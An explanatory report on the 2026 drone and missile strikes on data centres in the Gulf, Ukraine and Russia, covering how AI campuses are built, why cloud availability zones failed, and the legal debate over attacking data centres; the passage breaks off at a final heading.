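# Physical attack on AI data-centre campuses, and why they are still built above ground

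## AI campuses and the weapons that can reach them

An AI campus is a site where a company trains or runs AI models in a group of data-centre buildings that share power and a network. The largest cost tens of billions of dollars each. They cannot move, and their cooling equipment is large enough to identify in satellite images. In 2026, drones and missiles hit data centres in the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Iran, according to DW's *Iran war highlights the vulnerabilities of AI data centers* (2026), and in Ukraine and Russia, according to Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026). According to a Georgia Tech article, the first deliberate wartime attack on commercial data centres took place on 1 March, when Iranian drones struck two Amazon sites in the Emirates.

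Six months earlier the danger was still hypothetical, and War on the Rocks' *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* (2025) illustrated physical damage with an accident, the 2021 fire at the French hosting company OVHcloud, which took about 3.6 million websites offline. The attacks have not driven the industry underground. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the size of campuses from satellite images, permits and company documents. Its *AI data centers updates* lists OpenAI's campus at Abilene, Texas, as growing by a third on 1 November 2026, three weeks after Ukrainian drones hit the data centres of the Russian internet company Yandex. Whether building above ground is careless or a reasonable response to hard engineering limits depends first on what a campus consists of.

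### From the substation to the chips

High-voltage lines from the public grid end at a substation, where transformers lower the voltage to a level the buildings can use. Many campuses also have their own power plant. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes companies that start a site on natural gas turbines and connect it to the grid later. If the substation fails and the site has no second source, every building the substation supplies loses power at once.

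Backup power covers that gap. Batteries carry the load until the generators start, and the generators, usually diesel, then run for as long as they have fuel. Plans for one campus that serves the AI company Anthropic include 238 generators. Some newer designs omit backup power for the chips. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), where the grid is reliable enough, the company leaves out on-site generation and battery backup for its GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work), which saves money and building time. Without grid or backup power, the chips stop and lose any work not saved to storage.

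Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. Liquid flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes the heat to a loop of water. The water carries it out of the building to chillers, fans or cooling towers, which release it into the air. Microsoft's campus in Wisconsin uses 172 fans of 20 feet each for this last step, called heat rejection, according to Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter*. The heat is too concentrated to blow out through the side walls, so the equipment has to stand outdoors, which makes a campus hard to hide. Epoch AI's analysts can estimate how much power a site uses by identifying and measuring its chillers. If the cooling stops, the chips overheat and have to slow down or shut off, even if the servers are undamaged.

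The data halls hold the servers, which are stacked in cabinets called racks, a little over two metres tall. A strike here can damage the computers themselves, through either the explosion or its after-effects. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* quotes the notices Amazon sent to customers after the March attacks. They listed structural damage, disrupted power and further water damage from the company's own fire-suppression systems.

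Fibre-optic cables connect the campus to the outside at a few entry points, known as the network ingress. A campus that loses its fibre still has power and cooling, and its chips can continue work already loaded. But users can't send requests or receive answers, so they lose service just as they would in a blackout.

### Gigawatts and billions

People in the industry measure a campus by its electrical power, in megawatts (MW, a million watts) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), a site that draws one gigawatt uses about as much power as a million American homes. Published sizes often count only IT power, the capacity that serves the computing hardware. Cooling and other overheads add another 20 to 50 per cent.

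The table combines Epoch AI's current ranking with the log of updates and two Epoch AI site pages, *Colossus 2* and *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. New Carlisle's planned size comes from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

| Campus | IT power in 2026 | Estimated cost so far | Planned IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 MW | $35.8 billion in August, when it stood at 946 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
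| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | $39.3 billion | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | $31.2 billion | 824 MW, already reached |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | 369 MW in July | $14.0 billion | 2,263 MW in 2028, for $85.7 billion |

These figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI expects its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. The costs are less certain than they appear. Each works out at about $38 billion per gigawatt, which suggests that they were calculated from a standard price rather than taken from actual accounts. The estimates are still reliable enough to show the order of magnitude and how concentrated the capacity is. The three largest campuses hold about a fifth of the IT power at the 99 sites that Epoch AI covers.

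Most of the cost of an AI campus is computing hardware. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a typical campus cost $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including buildings, electrical plant, cooling, labour and land. An owner who lost the buildings but saved the racks would keep about two-thirds of the investment.

### Why an AI campus is not a large cloud data centre

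A cloud data centre rents out computing to many customers. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Alistair Speirs, a general manager at the company, contrasts the millions of separate applications in a traditional data centre with the "one complex job" that runs across an AI site. This difference changes how damage affects each kind of site. Cloud companies divide a region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres with their own power and network, so that a fault in one zone should leave the others running. A customer who keeps copies in two zones, or preferably two regions, can continue operating after losing a building.

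To train a large model, chips process a batch of data, share their results, adjust the model and start again, over and over. Every metre of cable between them adds delay. Microsoft therefore puts hundreds of thousands of GPUs on a single network and stacks its data halls on two floors to shorten the cables. Racks are getting denser for the same reason. An ordinary data centre commonly uses about 10 kilowatts per rack, while Microsoft's AI racks use about 140. Air cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so the racks are cooled with liquid.

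At 140 kilowatts each, about 7,000 racks would use a gigawatt of IT power. A rack covers around half a square metre, so 7,000 of them pushed together would fill roughly half a football pitch. The Abilene site covers more than 450 pitches. Real halls also need room for aisles, pipes, switches and storage, but the part that holds most of the value still takes up a small fraction of the land. Much of the rest is used to bring in power and remove heat, and any plan to bury a campus has to deal with the equipment that does this.

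AI chips are also harder to replace than ordinary servers. The Yandex supercomputers in the data centres that Ukraine struck ran on Nvidia A100 chips. Connor Martin points out in the Council on Foreign Relations article that Russia cannot easily buy more of these American-designed chips. An American company would not face an embargo, but it would have to compete for new chips with everyone else building data centres.

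The two types overlap. Two of the Yandex sites did both kinds of work, and operators can split a large AI campus among many users and jobs. Scale is a more awkward problem with the evidence. *Γιατί το Ιράν στοχοποιεί τα data centers των χωρών του Κόλπου;* (2026), an analysis in the Greek newspaper To Vima, puts the combined capacity of the region's data centres at 648 MW in 2024, which is less than Abilene has now. The Gulf attacks therefore show what drones do to cloud data centres of modest size, and any statement about a strike on a gigawatt campus extrapolates from them.

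### What can reach a campus

One-way attack drones caused most of the 2026 damage. These are cheap unmanned aircraft that carry an explosive charge and destroy themselves on their target. Published estimates give the best-known model, Iran's Shahed-136, a range of well over 1,000 kilometres and a price in the tens of thousands of dollars. Its warhead is small by military standards, but even a fairly light load of explosives can do a data centre lasting damage, according to an Associated Press report published by Fortune. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services* reports that the emphasis in the war in Ukraine has shifted from short-range drones in 2023 to mid-range drone strikes, which both sides have concentrated on since 2025.

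Cruise missiles fly like small jet aircraft, mostly at low altitude, and steer throughout the flight. Their published ranges run from a few hundred kilometres to over 2,000, and a modern one typically costs a million dollars or more. Ballistic missiles are launched upward by a rocket and fall on their target at several times the speed of sound. Defenders have minutes to react and need much more capable interceptors, the missiles or projectiles that destroy an incoming weapon. Governments class ballistic missiles by range: short up to 1,000 kilometres, medium up to 3,000, intermediate up to 5,500, and intercontinental beyond that. They cost from around a million dollars to tens of millions. Both types carry far heavier warheads than a Shahed.

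Bunker-penetrating bombs have a thick steel case and a delayed fuse, so they go through soil or concrete before they explode. They have almost no range of their own, so an aircraft has to bring them close to the target, and only heavy bombers can carry the largest. There would be no point in using them against a warehouse-like building on the surface, but they limit how much protection burial can provide.

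Saboteurs don't need long-range weapons to reach a campus. *Dateline Ashburn* (Marx, 2025), a report on the cluster of data centres in northern Virginia, treats break-ins and equipment tampering as a persistent risk and terrorist attacks as a rare one. Construction also gives saboteurs a way in, because a gigawatt site employs thousands of people from many firms and no operator can vet all of them thoroughly. Sabotage and air attack now overlap as well. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, agents launched small drones from trucks deep inside Russia, and in September an article in War on the Rocks suggested that someone could do the same to a data centre.

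Distance still gives most of the largest campuses considerable protection. They are in the American interior, out of reach of drones or medium-range missiles fired from any rival's territory. To hit them, an attacker would need intercontinental missiles or would have to launch from a ship, an aircraft or a truck. Campuses in the Gulf are within range of drones and medium-range missiles fired from a rival's territory.

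Existing security does little against airborne threats. The industry's standards concentrate on keeping intruders out, as Martin told the journalist Stokel-Walker in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*. Philip Wray, head of property at the insurer MSIG USA, told Goldman in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* that data centres are essentially giant warehouses and that there is little anyone can do to harden them against bombs and drones. But Peter Judge, an analyst at the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, suggested to Stokel-Walker that operators could put protective screens around generators and ventilation units. Wray and Judge may simply have different weapons in mind, since a screen that stops a light drone will not stop a ballistic missile.

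The number of weapons in an attack also matters, separately from their accuracy. In a saturation attack, the enemy sends more weapons at once than the defence can stop. To Vima reported that Iran had fired more than 4,000 projectiles, including ballistic missiles and drones, at the Gulf states by early April 2026. If the defenders had stopped 95% of them, a figure used here only for illustration, the leakage, or number of weapons that got through, would still have been more than 200. Interceptor stocks also run down. Fortune describes a shortage of American Patriot interceptors in Ukraine after the war with Iran drained supplies.

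A precision strike relies on guidance accurate enough to hit a chosen building, and it may need only one weapon. A saturation attack sends more weapons than the defences can intercept, so extra interceptors help until they run out. If an accurate missile gets past the interceptors, the owner can rely only on the strength of the building or on computing capacity located elsewhere. Cheap drones have blurred the distinction between the two kinds of attack, because they now arrive in large numbers and can also hit a particular building.

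### Three losses that reports run together

After an attack, journalists usually report that a data centre is "down", which can mean several things. Service may be interrupted, so that users cannot reach it. Data may be lost permanently because no usable copy exists elsewhere. Computing capacity may be destroyed, meaning that the machines no longer work and must be replaced.

Any of these can happen without the others. Damage to power or cooling can stop a site whose servers are intact, as Mint's *Decoded* observes, and then the only loss is service. In September 2026 a Russian attack destroyed the Kyiv data centre of the Ukrainian host MiroHost, but only about one customer in twenty was affected, because the company had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Amazon said in September that it could not restore data held only at two of its damaged sites in the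 Gulf, while most customers there were already working from other regions.

For an AI developer, the third loss matters relatively more. A trained model is a set of files that is easy to copy to another continent, so a chatbot can move to another site if that site has spare chips. Spare capacity on the scale of a gigawatt is harder to find, because owners who have paid this much for chips try to keep all of them busy. At the campuses that Epoch AI tracked in 2025, it took between one and 3.6 years in peacetime to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power.

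## Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, 2026

Before the war, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), ran one cluster of data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and another in Bahrain. It calls each cluster a region. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by launching hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring states. By September the Bahrain region was offline, the UAE region was badly impaired, and Amazon had told customers in both countries that it could not recover some of their data.

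### From "objects" to drones

On the afternoon of 1 March, Gulf time, "objects" struck an Amazon data centre in the UAE, "creating sparks and fire", according to the company's first notice, quoted in CRN's *‘Objects’ Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East*. When 404 Media asked about an Iranian attack, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied it and pointed to its status page.

The next morning a second UAE site and one in Bahrain lost power, about an hour apart according to Amazon's notices. Amazon attributed each failure to a "localized power issue", according to copies of the notices in *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a log kept by the outage tracker Pingoru. Amazon first mentioned drones about 36 hours after the first impact. It said that drones had directly struck two facilities in the UAE and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it, according to Bloomberg's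 *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The second and third sites failed while it was still 1 March on the American west coast, which may be why some accounts date all three strikes to 1 March and others to 2 March.

Amazon kept extending its recovery estimates. On 2 March it expected the Bahrain repair to take "many hours", then at least a day. On 30 April it estimated that recovery in the UAE would take several months, and it still listed 37 services there as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). From 3 March it sent its detailed updates privately to affected customers, so until September most of what outsiders knew came from customers' own status pages, anonymous sources and Iranian statements, which are not equally reliable.

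The record is least complete for Bahrain. On 24 March Amazon confirmed a disruption there after further drone attacks, but did not specify the location or any damage, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). At the start of April, Bahrain's interior ministry reported a fire at an unnamed company's premises after an Iranian attack. Pattanaik's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (2026) relays a Financial Times report, based on one person familiar with the matter, that an Iranian strike had damaged Amazon's operations there. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed on 2 April to have destroyed Amazon's centre, according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). They also claimed a strike on an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Amazon declined to comment at the time.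 In September it said that a second part of the Bahrain region had failed in April and taken the whole region down. The timing is consistent with the reported strike, but Amazon has not attributed the failure to any particular attack.

In July the Guards claimed that a missile strike had "attacked and destroyed" the central infrastructure of Amazon's Bahrain data centre. W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) found no confirmation on Amazon's status page. The strike remains an Iranian state claim, which is hard to check from outside because the region had been out of service since April and a new hit would have caused no new outage.

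Amazon posted its final assessment on 15 September in two updates, which *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) quotes. Amazon could not restore data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in mec1-az2, the part of the UAE region that was hit first. It promised further news on Bahrain in early 2027.

### How the damage spread

Shahed-136 drones struck the UAE sites, according to Just Security's legal analysis, *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and, at some sites, damage from the water used to fight the fires.

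The impact started a fire in the first building, and the fire department shut off both the outside power supply and the generators while it fought the flames, so the generators could not serve as backup. Water used to fight a fire can also ruin equipment that the blast and flames have spared. Amazon said in its notices about Bahrain, which Pingoru also copied, that to recover it had to repair the building and its cooling and power systems, coordinate with local authorities and make sure that staff could work safely.

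The Bahrain site lost power when the drone hit something nearby. It is unclear whether the drone missed the data centre or was aimed at something else. Either way, an attack on a military base or a port can disrupt a data centre next to it. Amazon has not said how many servers it lost at any of the sites, or how much of the loss came from fire, water or blast, so the case doesn't show how well computing hardware survives a hit.

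### Why three zones were not enough

Amazon divides each region into availability zones, which are meant to fail independently. According to AWS's *Availability Zones*, they do not share generators or cooling equipment, and Amazon designs them to draw power from separate substations. Zones in the same region are up to 100 kilometres apart, and the UAE region had three of them.

Some services copy data between zones automatically. Amazon's main storage service, S3, normally keeps every file across at least three zones and, according to AWS's *Data protection in Amazon S3*, can lose an entire zone without losing the file. Rented servers and their disks each sit in a single zone, and customers have to arrange their own duplicates. AWS's *Zonal services* gives the example of a customer who needs six servers and should therefore run nine, or 50% more, with three in each of three zones. If one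 zone fails, the customer still has six and doesn't have to start any new ones.

If two zones fail, that customer has three servers, half of what the work requires. Two zones failed in the UAE. Amazon said in a notice on Pingoru that S3 continued to work normally after the first zone lost power on 1 March, but that errors rose once the second was impaired. Customers also could not start replacement servers in the remaining zone. Within days they could save and retrieve new files, but many older files remained unavailable until Amazon could restore the damaged hardware.

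The arithmetic behind the design relies on independent faults. The chance that zones A and B both fail is the chance that A fails multiplied by the chance that B fails given that A has:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

If, for illustration, each of two zones has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day and the faults are independent, both will fail on the same day once in a million days on average. But an attacker who has just hit one zone can send the next drone to the other. If that raises the second zone's chance of failing to one in two, both will fail once in 2,000 days, 500 times as often. Amazon's list of the shared disasters that its zones should withstand includes earthquakes, floods, tornadoes, fires, and failures of power, water and fibre, but not armed attack. Amazon acknowledged in September that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services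 are designed to withstand".

Moving the zones further apart would give only limited protection. S3 and similar services write to several zones at once and wait for confirmation, so every extra kilometre slows them down. The AWS executive Peter DeSantis, quoted by Data Center Dynamics, gave a target of about one millisecond for a signal's round trip between zones. That allows roughly 100 kilometres of fibre between them, and a Shahed can fly at least ten times as far. Within a day the attacks had disabled parts of both the UAE and Bahrain regions, which are several hundred kilometres apart, so customers who had used one as the backup for the other were also affected.

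Amazon's statements about the third UAE zone, mec1-az1, conflict. In March the company said the zone was operating normally apart from some indirect effects. In September it listed the zone among those affected and said it was still working to recover customers' resources there. Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, a copy of Amazon's status feed, includes both statements but no explanation for the change. The March statement understated the disruption, since customers had been unable to start new servers in the zone since the morning of 2 March. But that problem came from the zone's dependence on its neighbours, and it would not obviously leave stored resources in need of recovery six months later. A later strike may have damaged the zone, or Amazon may have shut parts of it down, but there is no public evidence for either. The safest reading is that drones damaged two UAE zones and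 that the third is impaired for reasons Amazon has not given.

### Customers with copies elsewhere

According to Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026), the software company had a standby region and had moved all its services there by the morning of 3 March, with almost everything working. Securiti, which sells data-privacy software, could not move as quickly. It was still waiting on 17 March for Amazon to restore the second UAE zone, according to its *Major Service Disruption* (2026). In an update that Securiti passed on to its own customers, Amazon admitted that the Amazon backup tools people needed in order to leave were impaired too.

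Customers in Bahrain had more time, because only one zone failed in March. Amazon first advised them to move to another Bahrain zone, soon added the option of another region, and from 3 March strongly recommended leaving the Middle East. Most customers left before the second zone failed in April. Anyone who had followed only the first advice would still have had their data in Bahrain at that point. In an update to *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that cites Amazon's notice of 30 April, the database company MongoDB told its users that databases in Bahrain were not running and that nobody could move them to another region or restore them from backups there. On 3 September it said the problem was ongoing.

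In the UAE, the customers who lost data had kept it in a single zone, a risk Amazon explains in its documentation. The Bahrain loss is more troubling for the industry because it covers everything stored only in that region, including files that S3 had spread across several zones as intended. Amazon advertises S3 as designed for 99.999999999 per cent durability, an expected loss of one file in a hundred billion each year. That may well be a fair estimate for broken disks and ordinary accidents, but it does not account for the risk of war.

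Data-residency rules oblige some customers to keep certain data in a particular country, which can prevent them from keeping a copy in another region. According to Tech Policy Press, many affected companies had no real business in the Middle East and had not realised that their work ran through data centres there. Amazon's statements do not include the number of customers who lost data or the amount lost.

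These were cloud sites serving many customers, and no public account describes anyone training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, at any of them. The Gulf strikes are therefore weak evidence of how an attack would affect an AI campus. A training run that needs the whole site could not move to another zone, and the main loss would be destroyed chips, the damage Amazon has published least about. Ukraine's later strikes on Russian AI supercomputers are more direct evidence.

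### The military use that Iran alleged

Iranian state television said that the attacks concerned the role of the data centres in supporting "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". Iranian state media later gave more detail. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iran argued the US military had used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations. Tech Policy Press reports that the state media named Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as one of the systems involved.

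No public evidence confirms that these buildings did military work. The US military buys cloud services from Amazon, and reports suggest that it used Claude during the war. But Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, who wrote the Just Security analysis, note that American rules generally require cloud contractors to keep government data inside the United States or on military premises, so storing it in an Amazon building in the Gulf would have needed special permission. They think the military is more likely to have used the buildings to run AI tools than to store data, because a nearby data centre responds faster, but they have no evidence of this either.

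Iran had other reasons to choose these targets. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, argues that such strikes fit an Iranian strategy of hurting America's Gulf allies, using up their air defences and imposing economic costs. The Guards' later statements support this view, describing the April attack as retaliation for the killing of Iranians and the July one for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction. Iran also published lists of other technology companies and sites it considered legitimate targets, including the Stargate UAE campus in Abu Dhabi.

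### When soldiers and civilians share a data centre

People often call such a building "dual-use". Hathaway, Khan and Revkin, in *The Dangerous Rise of “Dual-Use” Objects in War*, stress that international law has no such category. An object is either civilian, in which case nobody may attack it, or a military objective. A military objective must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. This definition comes from a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the treaty, but customary law binds them to much the same rules.

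Whether a data centre is a lawful target depends on what it is used for now or will be used for in future. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon does not make every Amazon building a target. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept (2026) that legality depends on whether the specific facility is serving military operations at that moment. In the same article, Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, discussed the Amazon campus in Indiana where Anthropic partly trained Claude. He said that past training would not settle whether the site was a lawful target, but that it could become one if it were currently training a model that armed forces use in military operations. Klonowska and Schmitt also hold that earlier training is not enough.

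Under the prevailing view, an attacker that is unsure whether an object is a military target must treat it as civilian. Klonowska and Schmitt quote Iranian media as saying that Iran attacked "to identify" the role of the data centres, and they object that an attacker must establish this beforehand. The Intercept translates the purpose as to "highlight" that role, so their objection may depend on the translation. Even if it does, Iran still has the wider problem that it has published no evidence of what it knew.

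Lawyers draw different conclusions from the lack of public evidence that the sites did military work. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, call the strikes likely war crimes. Klonowska and Schmitt say that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no present or planned military use, but that the public record does not allow a definitive judgement. Their position is sounder. The lack of evidence counts heavily against Iran's justification, but whether anyone committed a crime would also depend on what Iranian commanders knew and intended. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, argues that nobody should consider data centres lawful targets. That is hard to reconcile with the definition of a lawful target when an army runs its targeting software in one. Kalpouzos, for instance, regards any centre that supports the Pentagon's joint cloud programme as a lawful target.

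If Iran was right about the military use, then on the dominant view the whole building became a military objective. The rule of proportionality still prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. When an attacker cannot hit only part of a building, the United States and Israel treat the whole building as one military object, so they do not count damage to the civilian servers inside it, although they do count harm to people in the building and to neighbouring property. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count the civilian servers too.

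This disagreement matters for data centres because a drone cannot target a single customer's racks. On the American view, the whole building is therefore a lawful target, but Moffet and Travers argue that an attack which cannot separate military from civilian servers may be indiscriminate and therefore unlawful.

The attacker would also have to count foreseeable harm outside the building, such as injuries to patients if an outage deprived them of critical medical services. Trouble with a banking app would count only if it led to physical harm such as serious hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether loss of function alone counts, or whether data is an "object" that an attack can damage. It is therefore unclear whether the permanent loss of customers' records in Bahrain counts.

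If an army keeps copies of its data in several places, destroying one building gains the attacker little, so the law tolerates little civilian harm. But losing an AI campus whose scarce, advanced chips run or update military AI could seriously disrupt operations, so by this reasoning the legal case for attacking it would be stronger than for attacking an ordinary storage site.

Even if an attack is proportionate, the attacker must take feasible precautions. According to the Red Cross, an attacker who could cut off the military's access with a cyber operation, or damage only the part of the site that holds military servers, would have to do that instead. The information needed to do this is hard to get. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that even cloud providers may not know exactly what their services support.

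The defending side must also do what is feasible to protect civilians from the effects of attacks. Moffet and Travers conclude that states should physically separate military data centres from civilian ones, much as they may not put a munitions factory in a residential area. South Korea has a dedicated defence data centre, and Amazon makes self-contained modular ones for the Pentagon. Klonowska and Schmitt suggest that an army which has to share a building should at least avoid those that hold health or banking data. Hickey and colleagues, of the law firm Mayer Brown, also advise companies to separate military and civilian work, but they doubt that many can do it yet. When a government buys the same commercial service as everyone else, the provider may be unable to separate the government's work from that of other customers.

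## Russia's strikes on data centres in Kyiv, September 2026

In mid-September 2026, Russia began systematically attacking the small number of buildings in Kyiv where many internet providers, hosting companies and broadcasters kept equipment. The confirmed strikes in the Gulf, by contrast, hit the sites of a single company. Russia's earlier strikes had been occasional. A missile destroyed a government backup data centre in February 2022, and an attack on 2 July 2026 damaged a large commercial one. Prime Minister Serhiy Koretskyi later said that Russia had damaged about ten data centres in Kyiv in September, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. Kyiv has about 27 of the country's 43 commercial data centres, so if all ten were commercial, Russia damaged more than a third of the city's commercial data centres in a month.

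### The September strikes

The fullest chronology comes from the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI (2026), which takes some of its dates and targets from Russia's Defence Ministry. The first target was BeMobile, which runs one of Ukraine's largest commercial data centres. Cloud companies that rented space there had temporary failures and moved most of their services to backup sites. The building holds up to 400 racks, which would draw about 4 MW at the 10 kW per rack common in ordinary data centres. That is about a two-hundredth of the IT power at Abilene. By 17 September, strikes had also damaged the De Novo data centre and two buildings of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, which said its services were still running.

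The attack on 23 September was the first that many people noticed. Ukraine's digital ministry said that about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv had internet problems, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's latest target*. Those problems could include unstable connections, so fewer households may have been cut off completely. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers* that the provider UTELS lost power to its core equipment but reconnected most customers within about two hours. Another provider, Pavutyna, temporarily lost nearly half its network.

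By the next day the hosting company MiroHost had lost the data centre that housed its Ukrainian servers. Its competitor CityHost had also lost equipment and was trying to load its backups onto machines abroad, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes data centers again with Kyiv facing internet outages* (2026). On 25 September a strike damaged a data centre belonging to the telecoms company Datagroup. The company said customer data was intact and its services were running from backup sites.

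Russia hit the data centre of Cosmonova, which carries video for broadcasters, on 25 September and again within about a day, and the company closed it for good. Cosmonova had copies of its customers' data elsewhere. The channels Novyny.LIVE and Armiia TV suspended broadcasting, and the video players on the public broadcaster's website stopped working, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations*.

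### Second strikes

Several other operators reported more than one strike or appeared more than once in Russian claims. The table combines RTVI's chronology with later reports from LB.ua and RBC-Ukraine, another Ukrainian news site.

| Operator | First strike | Later strike | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeMobile | Mid-September | Russia claimed one on 20 September | Most cloud services had moved after the first strike |
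| Parkovy | 24 September | More by 1 October | Closed; customer data moved to sites in the EU |
| Cosmonova | 25 September | 25 or 26 September | Closed |
| Datagroup | 25 September | 19 October | Site destroyed |
| Omega Telecom | Russia claimed one on 27 September | By 6 October | Stopped operating |

After the first strike, Datagroup's backup sites kept its services running while it had a damaged building to repair. A ballistic missile attack on 19 October destroyed the equipment and infrastructure there and made the site impossible to restore. Russia announced its second strike on BeMobile after reports that the company had dealt with the effects of the first. An owner who repairs a data centre during a war therefore risks losing the replacement equipment as well. For a hosting company that equipment is some servers, but for the owner of an AI campus it would be scarce chips worth billions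 of dollars.

The campaign continued through the autumn. On 20 October a strike damaged a site of the hosting company GigaCenter. On 2 December Russia's Defence Ministry claimed a drone strike on a data centre in Dnipro. The extent of the damage was still unknown when the Russian technology site CNews reported the claim.

### Why a few buildings mattered so much

Much of the equipment that failed belonged to colocation customers, companies that put their own servers or network equipment in somebody else's data centre and pay for space, power, cooling and connections. This is much cheaper than building a data centre, but a strike on the building can stop every tenant's business.

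Providers also use these buildings to exchange traffic. An internet exchange point is a set of network switches that lets many networks pass traffic directly to one another without paying a larger network to carry it. Connecting 100 networks to one another individually would take 4,950 links, while an exchange needs only 100, one for each network. The most convenient place for an exchange is a building where many networks already have equipment, and each network that joins makes the building more attractive to others. Most Ukrainian exchange points are in Kyiv or Crimea, according to a speaker at a meeting of RIPE, a forum for network operators.

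This concentration helps explain why the strikes disrupted services far from Kyiv. The internet provider Crazy Network said that a missile had hit a central traffic exchange in the capital, and its customers in the Vinnytsia and Khmelnytskyi regions lost their connections. Public transport displays in other regions stopped working. Vitalii Balashov, a deputy digital minister, told RBC-Ukraine that a city's information boards may run on servers in Kyiv and fail when the Kyiv site does if there is no copy elsewhere.

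Public evidence does not show how many of the outages came from the same building. None of the three providers that first reported trouble on 23 September would say whether they shared a data centre, according to Mediasat's *Russian strike on Kyiv data centers knocks out service* (2026). Ukrainian officials also withhold the number of sites hit and details of the damage, because Russia could use this information to correct its next strikes.

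### Why the internet kept working

Routers constantly exchange lists of the addresses they can reach. When a link fails, the routers at either end withdraw the routes that used it, and others switch to an alternative, often within minutes. This works only if another physical path exists and has enough capacity for the extra traffic. Ukraine has many such paths. For *The Resilience of the Ukrainian Internet Segment* (2023), Alex Semenyaka of RIPE's coordination centre traced connections between small measuring devices around the country. Most paths crossed an exchange point, but they used many different ones, and no single exchange was dominant.

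The market is also unusually fragmented. Thousands of companies sell internet access, and many have their own equipment sites and long-distance lines. The consultant Oleksandr Hlushchenko told the television channel 24 Kanal that if Ukraine had only a few large providers, as he says much of Europe does, Russia would have destroyed the network long ago. He probably overstates the protection. Fragmentation helps to the extent that the companies use different buildings and cables, and a hundred providers with equipment in one building can all fail together.

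Duplicate equipment and sites abroad also limited the disruption. Pavutyna restored almost its whole network by switching to backup equipment, according to RBC-Ukraine. Etherlink, a provider in central Kyiv, could not quickly repair its main node and had to look for a new site for the core of its network. MiroHost's founder, Oleksandr Olshansky, told RBC-Ukraine that about 150 of its 20,000 to 25,000 customers had no copy elsewhere or had been unable to switch to it. That is less than 1 per cent of its customers, while roughly 5 per cent used the destroyed site, so most customers at that site probably had a working backup.

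Anatolii Frolenkov, a representative of the exchange point 1-IX, told the Kyiv Independent that spreading equipment over several places, including foreign ones, limits the damage from each strike but is expensive, and that many providers don't have enough backup equipment. Former government telecoms officials and industry representatives were more optimistic and estimated that about 90 per cent of the sector's infrastructure was ready for such attacks. Both accounts could be right if large operators, which own most of the infrastructure, are well prepared and many small ones are not.

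Small providers have little money for backup infrastructure. Oleksandr Poliudov, the owner of UTELS, said that rising repair and backup costs would make it hard to keep monthly prices at 300 to 350 hryvnias (less than $10), according to Finance.ua. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, also expects the strikes to raise prices. It sees the campaign as an attempt to weaken Ukraine's economy after Russian offensives failed in 2026, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026).

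### Russia's justification and the air-raid alerts

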